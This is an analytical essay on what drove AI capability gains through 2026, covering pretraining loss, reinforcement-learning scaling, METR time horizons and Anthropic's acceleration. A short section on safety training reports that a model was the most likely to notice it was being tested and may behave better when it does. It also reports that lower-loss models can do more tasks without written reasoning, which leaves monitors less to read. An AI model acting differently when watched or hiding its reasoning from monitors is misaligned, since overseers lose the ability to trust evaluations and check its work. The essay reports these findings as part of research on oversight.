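The largest frontier models are probably nowhere near this point. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, which is more than 2,000 per parameter and over 100 times the amount the Chinchilla law recommends. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. A trillion-parameter model trained once on Beam's 13.7 trillion tokens would have about 14 tokens per parameter.

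Small models are more exposed to this problem because developers often train them on far more text per parameter. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A developer that chooses a small base model to save money on rollouts could therefore end up with a model that is harder to improve later. Springer and colleagues didn't test RL, which may change a model less than the fine-tuning they used, so it isn't clear how much this would matter for a reasoning model.

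### What pretraining loss and capability scores show

Frontier developers don't publish the kind of controlled experiments that small teams can run. The closest thing is a set of figures that Kaplan released in December 2026, which pair the pretraining loss of each model with its score on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Reports by 机器之心 give the following values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
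|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss. Kaplan uses these pairs to argue against OpenAI's proposal for common limits based on loss, because a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

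Newer models from Anthropic show the same pattern. In 2026, the score rose from 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 to 174.6 for Fable 5.1, while the loss barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.248.

The same table also contains evidence that pretraining matters. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. OpenAI hasn't released a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's later training. If the gains from pretraining and later training simply added up, that model would score about 159. A much higher score would mean that a better base model makes RL more effective, and a much lower one would mean that RL and pretraining largely teach the same things. GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, as Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so RL on it would have been expensive.

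Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees pretraining as the source of new abilities and RL as one of several ways to bring them out. In the article where OpenAI published its losses, he points out that GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, and that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. On this account, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 came from abilities that the base model already had. Kaplan's pairs can't show whether this is right, because scores rise in the same way whether later training creates an ability or makes an existing one reliable. Comparing GPT-4o's base model with o3 over hundreds of attempts would be more informative.

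But even if Pachocki is right about where abilities come from, pretraining may not have set the pace in those years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model about a year and a half later. The company already had a base model good enough for step-by-step reasoning to help, but it lacked a training method that made full use of it.

There is some evidence that certain abilities need a lower loss. Du (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a particular level. Similarly, Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once the company moved to one with a loss of about 0.76. That model also had later training, so its lower loss may not have been the only cause. Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), thinks loss tends to set a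 lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit.

### What these comparisons leave uncontrolled

The pairs don't isolate the effect of RL. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 write many more tokens before answering than GPT-4o does, so some of their advantage comes from using more compute per answer. Fine-tuning and mid-training may also have changed. Although o1 and o3 reportedly share GPT-4o's base model, o3's loss is 0.002 lower. That could be measurement error, or OpenAI may have trained the base model a little further.

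Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal base models either. Du found that models with the same loss perform equally well on many tasks even if they differ in size and amount of data, but those models shared a source of text, tokenizer and architecture. Three Claude models could all have a loss of 0.279 while differing in what they know. Because OpenAI measures loss on code, a base model could become much better at chemistry or Chinese with little change in its measured loss. Zvi also mentions that OpenAI measures loss on a small set of text.

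Changing the tokenizer can change a model's loss without changing its ability to predict text. If a new tokenizer packs the same text into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token covers more text and the average loss per token rises by about 5 percent, for example from 0.86 to about 0.905. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published figures adjust for this. If they don't, the base models improved more between those two than the losses suggest. The change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 if both use the same base model.

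A pretraining choice can also worsen the loss without making the final model worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan gives the example of changing how quickly the step size shrinks near the end of pretraining. Adding a second training objective can have the same effect. Developers that optimise for the result after RL might therefore choose a base model that doesn't have the lowest loss.

Comparisons between the companies are also unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic tested Claude models in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public versions. This matters less for comparisons within one company. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is probably too large for these uncertainties to reverse, but they make it difficult to say how much of it came from RL.

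### How a stronger base model can help with safety training

Better pretraining can have some benefits that capability scores don't measure. Kaplan published results for four models that Anthropic post-trained at about the same time, from increasingly large and capable base models. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan thinks that stronger base models learn more general lessons from alignment training, and that heavy RL can magnify a mistake in any one of Anthropic's thousands of environments.

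Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice it was being tested, and a model may behave better when it notices. A stronger base model can also make oversight harder. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read.

These effects could influence release dates. If a small base model needs repeated repair after heavy RL, the developer may lose some of the time it saved by skipping pretraining. If a larger model conceals more of its reasoning, building better monitors could delay its release.

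### When a developer has to start again

A developer can sometimes keep improving one base model for years. Zvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. OpenAI did build new base models in that time, including the larger GPT-4.5, so the progress he describes came at roughly the same loss but not from a single model.

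Before paying for a long RL run, a developer can test whether its base model still has room to improve. It can collect 1,000 tasks that customers would value and have the model attempt each one 128 times. If the model sometimes succeeds, RL can reinforce the successful attempts. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters in use per token and rollouts of 500,000 tokens, the test would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a hundredth of 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If the model never succeeds on most of the tasks, the developer can try shorter versions of them, and then mid-training on the skills they require.

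When mid-training can fix a shortcoming left by pretraining, it does so with little compute. The two Olmo 3 mid-training runs each used less than 2 percent as many tokens as pretraining. At that rate, a project that spent four months on pretraining would need about two and a half days on the same chips for one mid-training run. The developer could try several runs with different data, although the RL needed to compare them would take longer.

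An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that mid-training is worth trying before a developer puts all its compute into RL. They divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL, counting each RL token as five-thirds of a mid-training token because the model has to generate it as well as learn from it. On the hardest problems, combining the two did 10.8 percent better than RL alone. Giving RL only 20 percent of the compute produced the best first-attempt results on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems benefited from giving RL most of it.

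Mid-training can therefore correct missing habits and some gaps in the data, but it can't make a model cheaper to run. If a base model is too expensive to run for the number of rollouts it needs, the developer can train a smaller model on its answers, a method called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that, unlike RL, distillation from a stronger model let a smaller one solve problems its base model couldn't, even when both had many attempts. Distillation is useful for smaller and cheaper releases, but a company whose best model has reached its limit has no stronger model of its own to copy, so it needs a new base model or a better training method.

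The developer also has to start work on that new base model before it knows whether the old one has reached its limit. In the hypothetical schedule, waiting until RL stops helping would leave the company with 11 months of small improvements. Starting early uses compute, but the estimate for Claude Mythos suggests that a large final run takes only a small share of a leading developer's yearly capacity. A company with enough compute would do better to prepare a new base model while it continues RL on the old one.

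This overlap also hides pretraining delays from customers. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, but smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and that outsiders can't verify the run's original date or its new one.

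Given the stage lengths in the hypothetical schedule, the postponed model would appear around September 2027 instead of July. Until then, Anthropic can keep improving its existing base models, and one of its unreleased models already has a lower loss than any it has released. A six-week delay in pretraining may therefore take more than half a year to affect releases. If Anthropic needed a new base model for every improvement, customers would notice the delay much sooner.

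## Whether gains from reinforcement learning will slow

Some observers think much of the progress since 2024 was a one-time boost from expanding RL while it was still a tiny part of training compute. If so, derived releases will soon bring smaller improvements, and developers will need new base models more often.

### Why the first increases were cheap

If RL makes up a share s of a model's training compute, multiplying RL by k and leaving the rest alone multiplies the total by

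1 + s × (k − 1).

When RL is 1 percent of the total, ten times as much RL adds only 9 percent to training compute. When it's half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The costs for a developer that starts at 1 percent and increases RL tenfold three times are as follows:

| Tenfold increase | RL's share before | Change in total compute | RL's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 9% more | 9% |
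| Second | 9% | 83% more | 50% |
| Third | 50% | 5.5 times as much | 91% |

Once RL makes up nearly all of training, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's total training compute. On Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year, another tenfold increase would take 17 months. Developers had been making increases of that size from one model to the next. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

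RL's share of compute has varied widely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, RL took 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining. Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* cites a chart from Grok 4's launch suggesting that xAI used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably close.

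Leading developers probably have enough compute for at least one more tenfold increase in RL. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most Claude models of 2026 used, would take between 0.5 and 1 percent of the computation that Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could do in a year. If half of such a run were RL, ten times as much RL would raise the share to between 3 and 6 percent. Another tenfold increase would raise it to between 25 and 50 percent, leaving less compute for customers and experiments.

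### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that even large increases in RL compute yield only small gains. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, as compute grows about a hundredfold. The score rose from about 20 to 80 percent when the extra compute went into longer reasoning before each answer, but only from about 33 to 66 percent when it went into RL. RL's slope is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 percent through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute.

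That figure is approximate. At 33 points per hundredfold increase in RL, a 60-point gain needs about 4,300 times as much RL. In a later OpenAI chart, the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase, and at that rate a 60-point gain needs about 7,400 times as much.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last. Matching such a step through longer reasoning requires reasoning roughly a thousand times as long, according to two estimates he cites. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning does, matching the step takes a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord thinks developers had already increased RL by about that much by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by something like a million.

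Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much these charts can show, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, there are few data points, and the company had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was cheap. Better methods could also make the slope steeper. Doubling it would reduce the 10,000-fold increase in compute to a hundredfold one, since the same gain would take two tenfold increases instead of four. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as steeply as standard GRPO, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's.

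Comparing RL with longer reasoning also makes sense only for tasks that a model can solve either way. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of extra reasoning. But it agrees with Ord that RL achieves this largely by making longer reasoning useful, which raises the cost of each answer. That cost tends to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

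### How much a model learns from each attempt

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that RL gives a model very little information, which may explain the poor returns. In pretraining, each token gives the model at most about 16 bits, and about 3 bits for most of the run because much of the text is predictable. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, a whole rollout gives at most one bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 for a rollout of a million.

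A rollout gives a full bit only when the model has an even chance of passing. If it passes with probability p, the average information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a 2 percent pass rate, near the bottom of the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, this is only 0.14 bits.

RL's low information per token will slow its gains only if that information falls further as training goes on. If RL always gave a ten-thousandth as much information per token as pretraining, every gain would take more compute, but later gains wouldn't be harder to get than earlier ones. Longer rollouts do lower the rate. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and the May 2025 version about 23,000, which would roughly halve the information per token.

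Some information is also more useful than the rest. Ord acknowledges that a model can nearly always use the knowledge that it succeeded, while much of what pretraining teaches is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Graders that give partial credit can also supply more than one bit of information.

He suspects that RL will make models very good at what they practise but improve them less at everything else. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some support, having found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But developers deliberately concentrated on those subjects, so the pattern doesn't show that RL would work badly in other subjects once they had good graders.

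### What happens as one RL run gets longer

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns directly, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar ones they had held back. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate near the start of RL and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, M is the midpoint, where the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness. Take a hypothetical run that starts at 20 percent, with a ceiling of 60 percent, a midpoint of 5,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2:

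| GPU-hours | Success rate | Points below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 8 |
| 20,000 | 57.6% | 2.4 |
| 40,000 | 59.4% | 0.6 |
| 80,000 | 59.8% | 0.2 |

Doubling a run from 5,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 12 points, while doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000 adds less than half a point. At 40,000 GPU-hours, a developer gains much more from raising the score at which the run levels off than from continuing the run.

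A larger model raised the ceiling a lot. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, although both slowed early progress. In the initial experiments, a different training objective raised it too, and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted it from 52 to 61 percent. Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. For instance, letting some chips keep generating rollouts while others updated the model saved time but reached about the same final result.

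Khatri and colleagues also combined the best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, and undid them one at a time. The distinction became less clear, because most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. The precise arithmetic, for example, made little difference to the smaller model in this test, though it still helped Scout. A fix that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may therefore do little for a good one.

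Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results well up to 45,000. Both curves were extrapolated to only two to three times the compute they were fitted to. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the longest run used roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A frontier developer can use the same method, but it can't assume that its own models have the same ceilings.

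### Whether tasks or compute runs out first

The ceiling in the formula applies to one model and one set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues used more compute by training on the same problems again, and ScaleRL permanently drops any problem that the model passes at least 90 percent of the time. The curve may therefore flatten because the model has little left to learn from those problems. Success rates, including the AIME scores in Ord's argument, also can't exceed 100 percent, so their curves must flatten eventually.

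A developer could test whether too few tasks are limiting gains by giving copies of one model the same amount of RL on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 tasks. If the copies trained on more tasks levelled off at higher performance, the number of tasks would be the limit. If all three followed the same curve, the developer would gain more from using more compute or a larger model.

Two of Khatri and colleagues' experiments came close to testing this. In one, using more problems in each batch, with fewer rollouts of each, made almost no difference, but the total number of problems stayed the same. In the other, training on mathematics and code together produced a predictable curve for each subject, which suggests that a developer can add a new kind of task without making RL unpredictable.

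DeepSeek's account of V4.1-Flash fits the idea that tasks run out first, though the company also increased its RL compute. Epoch AI likewise believes that better and more diverse tasks have done much to improve RL since o3. It also believes that developers have put much of their effort into new fields instead of pushing RL as far as possible in mathematics and coding. If each field has its own S-shaped curve, overall progress can continue after the older curves flatten, as long as developers can find new fields and build graders for them.

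### A forecast of a slowdown

In February 2026 a writer on LessWrong noted that METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Based on the idea of a one-time boost, the writer's best guess was that growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to the older rate in 2027, as RL came to use a sizable share of compute.

METR's main figure is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure after timing people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. METR then estimates how a model's success falls as tasks get longer. In its usual form, the relationship is

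ln[p/(1 − p)] = b × ln(H/t),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, b is how sharply success falls with length, and H is the horizon. When t equals H, the chance is one half. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours, and it may finish much sooner.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is still a tenfold increase a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The best public models had reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

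Two rougher checks give similar rates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By that rule, OpenAI's gain of 16.4 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.7 months, though the company uses its own version of the index.

The other check uses real research tasks at OpenAI. Between March and October, the success rate on tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. Because success falls as tasks get longer, this gain can be converted into task length. It equals 1.5 doublings using the March relationship between success and task length, or 2.3 using the October one, which is one doubling every 3 to 4.6 months. Changes in which tasks researchers delegated could explain some of the gain.

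### Why the trend doesn't yet settle the question

The measure is least precise for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person. METR has since added longer tasks.

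The uncertainty is large enough to hide a recent slowdown. If the model with the 27-hour horizon came out between September and November, the horizon doubled every six to eight months from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours, about as fast as the forecast predicted. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was three to four months. The 12-hour and 27-hour figures also come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them can't show whether progress slowed.

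The longer trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent change would put it between about 3.2 and 4 months, still far from seven. The analysis couldn't test one bias that might matter more. If METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

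However, equal growth in the time horizon doesn't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed the 30-minute mark by March 2025, so part of the earlier speed-up may have come from measuring difficulty in human time rather than from faster progress. Growth since then isn't affected by this, so it is better evidence against a slowdown.

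METR's main tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and RL works best on such tasks. Models do worse when the work needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models have still improved at this, with recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Developers have probably used the most RL compute on coding, so if compute were the limit, gains on METR's coding tasks should be among the first to slow. A shortage of reliable graders would first slow gains in work that needs judgement, which the time horizon mostly leaves out.

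Even if we knew the time horizon exactly, we couldn't isolate the effect of RL. The forecast assumed that RL would take up a large share of compute, and Anthropic's totals for 2026 don't show whether it did. Other inputs also improved, and Zvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The returns from RL could have fallen in 2026 while better base models kept the time horizon growing at the same rate.

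By the end of 2027, when the forecast ends, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 360 hours at the current rate, or to about 100 hours if the doubling time returned to seven months. Telling these two rates apart will require tasks that take people weeks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. With 360-hour tasks, this would take 36,000 hours and cost more than $11 million at the same hourly rate.

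## What caused the faster progress of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both sped up in 2026, but the public evidence differs for each. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic let METR inspect its internal records and measure how quickly its finished models were gaining capability. The two speedups may also have different causes, because a company can build better base models without its finished models improving much faster, and vice versa.

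### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki published the losses in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures them on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff saying they trust this test more than others because the code has never been public, so a model can't do well just by memorising it.

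A loss of L means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), taking the geometric mean over the whole text. Converted in this way, the losses look like this:

| Model | Date | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |
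| Unreleased model | not released | about 0.73 | 48% |

Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. The loss changed little up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. If GPT-5.2's loss was about 0.90, the loss fell by 0.14 over the next eleven months, or about 0.15 a year. METR's fit gives nearly the same rate, 0.156 a year since February 2026, up from 0.022 a year before then.

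That sevenfold speed-up shrinks to about fourfold if only record-setting base models count. GPT-4.5 lowered the record from 0.91 to 0.876 in just under two years, or 0.017 a year. GPT-6.2 then lowered it to 0.76 in 21 months, or 0.07 a year. Zvi notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about as well as GPT-4.5. The first part of the fall therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached 14 months earlier.

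The capabilities of finished models didn't accelerate nearly as much as the fall in loss did. By OpenAI's own index, they have recently grown only about 17 percent faster than Epoch AI estimates they have grown across the whole industry since late 2024. Either a lower loss takes time to produce better products, or much of the gain in predicting code doesn't help with the tasks in the index.

### Whether the fall is real

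Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but thinks it's possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that it used little held-out data. A small sample would make each figure less exact, but it's unlikely to produce a false bend by itself, because every model predicts the same text and unusually easy text would lower all the losses.

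The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could explain part of the flat stretch. If the new tokenizer used 5 percent fewer tokens for the same text and OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o would have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05 instead of almost nothing. The curve would then be flat for a year and a half rather than almost three years. But this correction doesn't affect the fall in 2026 if the later models all use the newer tokenizer.

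The choice of test matters more. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, they could have become much better at predicting code and only slightly better at predicting anything else. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text written by its earlier models. If the snapshot is recent enough to include code by OpenAI's agents, newer models may also predict that code well because they have learned the agents' style.

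As a partial check, Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2, on the same code with the same tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI's low losses are therefore less likely to come from company code leaking into its training data, because the same leak would have had to reach Microsoft. The result doesn't rule out a general shift towards code, which both companies could have made. The best test would run all the models on several kinds of recent human writing and measure the loss per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

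### Investment, recovery or automation

Pachocki credits the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The timing supports his explanation. In the hypothetical schedule, a new base model takes 11 months, so preparation for GPT-5.5 would have begun in about May 2025, when the best public models succeeded only half the time on tasks of an hour or two. Agents that weak could have helped with code but probably not with the main decisions. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company trained on a record number of GPUs.

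But OpenAI says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI's share of the work could grow suddenly, as it did in mathematics, where OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year before solutions began to arrive in quick succession. He argues that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, so a model might find many of them at once. He admits that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which would slow such discoveries.

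The LessWrong user gw suggests instead that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled for two years, and that the steep fall in loss came from fixing this and then catching up. This is compatible with Pachocki's account, since fixing a pretraining programme takes research and chips. The main difference is that gw's explanation implies the steep fall will end once OpenAI has caught up, whereas on Pachocki's account the loss can keep falling for as long as investment continues.

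By a rough calculation, OpenAI was about 0.10 behind steady progress in December 2025. A straight line from GPT-4's loss in March 2023 to GPT-6.2's in November 2026 falls by 0.041 a year. It reaches 0.80 by December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was still at about 0.90. OpenAI had fully caught up with the line by GPT-6.2. The line doesn't reach 0.73 until nine months later, but OpenAI already has a model at that level. Part of that lead comes from comparing an unreleased model with release dates, but it's some evidence that the loss kept falling after OpenAI had caught up.

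### What the flat stretch implies about data

OpenAI made little progress in pretraining for almost three years, but a shortage of text may not have been the reason. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted that people mostly blamed a lack of good data for disappointing results from larger pretraining runs, but that the public evidence also fitted the simpler explanation that more pretraining on good data might just bring low returns.

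GPT-4.5 is evidence against a hard limit on data. It reached a loss of 0.876 in the middle of the flat stretch, so OpenAI had enough text to get well below GPT-4's loss by training a larger model. But for much of this period the company kept building on GPT-4o's base model, which left the loss almost unchanged. The flat stretch is mostly a result of that choice, so we can infer little from it about what a new pretraining run would have achieved.

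The recovery is more informative. Web text grows by about 3 percent a year, so OpenAI can't have cut its models' loss by 16 percent in eleven months by waiting for people to write more. It must have used some combination of larger models, better training methods, private data and synthetic text. If data had been holding OpenAI back before 2026, money and research were enough to get around the shortage. The conclusion is weaker for subjects other than programming, because models can write new code and run it to check that it works, but have no comparable way to check an essay on medieval law.

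### Anthropic's loss curve

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports on the loss curve that Jared Kaplan published for Anthropic's successive Claude models. The loss fell by about 10 percent between the Sonnet models of 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 16 percent, because the two companies test on different text.

The curve can show when Anthropic changed its base model. A commenter in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) concluded from Kaplan's chart that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. Fable 5 also used that base model, and Fable 5.1 then scored higher on Anthropic's AECI at almost the same loss.

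Anthropic therefore made one large improvement in pretraining before April 2026, then kept improving its models with nearly the same pretraining loss. A better base model may explain the jump to Mythos Preview, but it can't explain much of the progress in the following months. METR has the best evidence on what caused that later progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They wanted to know whether capabilities were growing faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. According to the passages Zvi quotes from the report, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, and records of how efficient its pretraining and RL had become. They also saw staff surveys, code statistics and spending on agents, and did about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld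 a few items it considered too sensitive.

KSL reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's overall conclusions depended on the removed material, but METR could publish them freely and disclose that dependence. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

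The main published result is that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also considered the evidence that Anthropic removed, judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are growing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

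The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in the trend but not in what the index measures. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

According to Zvi, METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These expectations make it less likely that METR found an acceleration because it was looking for one.

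The acceleration is much weaker for the industry as a whole. In Epoch AI's data, the best score of any public model rose from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 9.4 points in 203 days, or 17 points a year. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024, so the recent rate is only about 1.2 times as fast. The scores are uncertain by about 2 points for Gemini and 3 for Fable, so the true rate could be well above or below 17. The period also ends before the summer, when Amodei thought progress became drastically faster.

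### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. The percentage applies to the increase in speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. At 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 0.72 of that, so without AI, Anthropic would be advancing at 1.18 times its old rate. AI therefore makes its progress about 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Other values within METR's range give quite different answers:

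| Growth compared with the old rate | AI's share of the increase | Growth without AI's contribution | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.18 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 51% | 1.44 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

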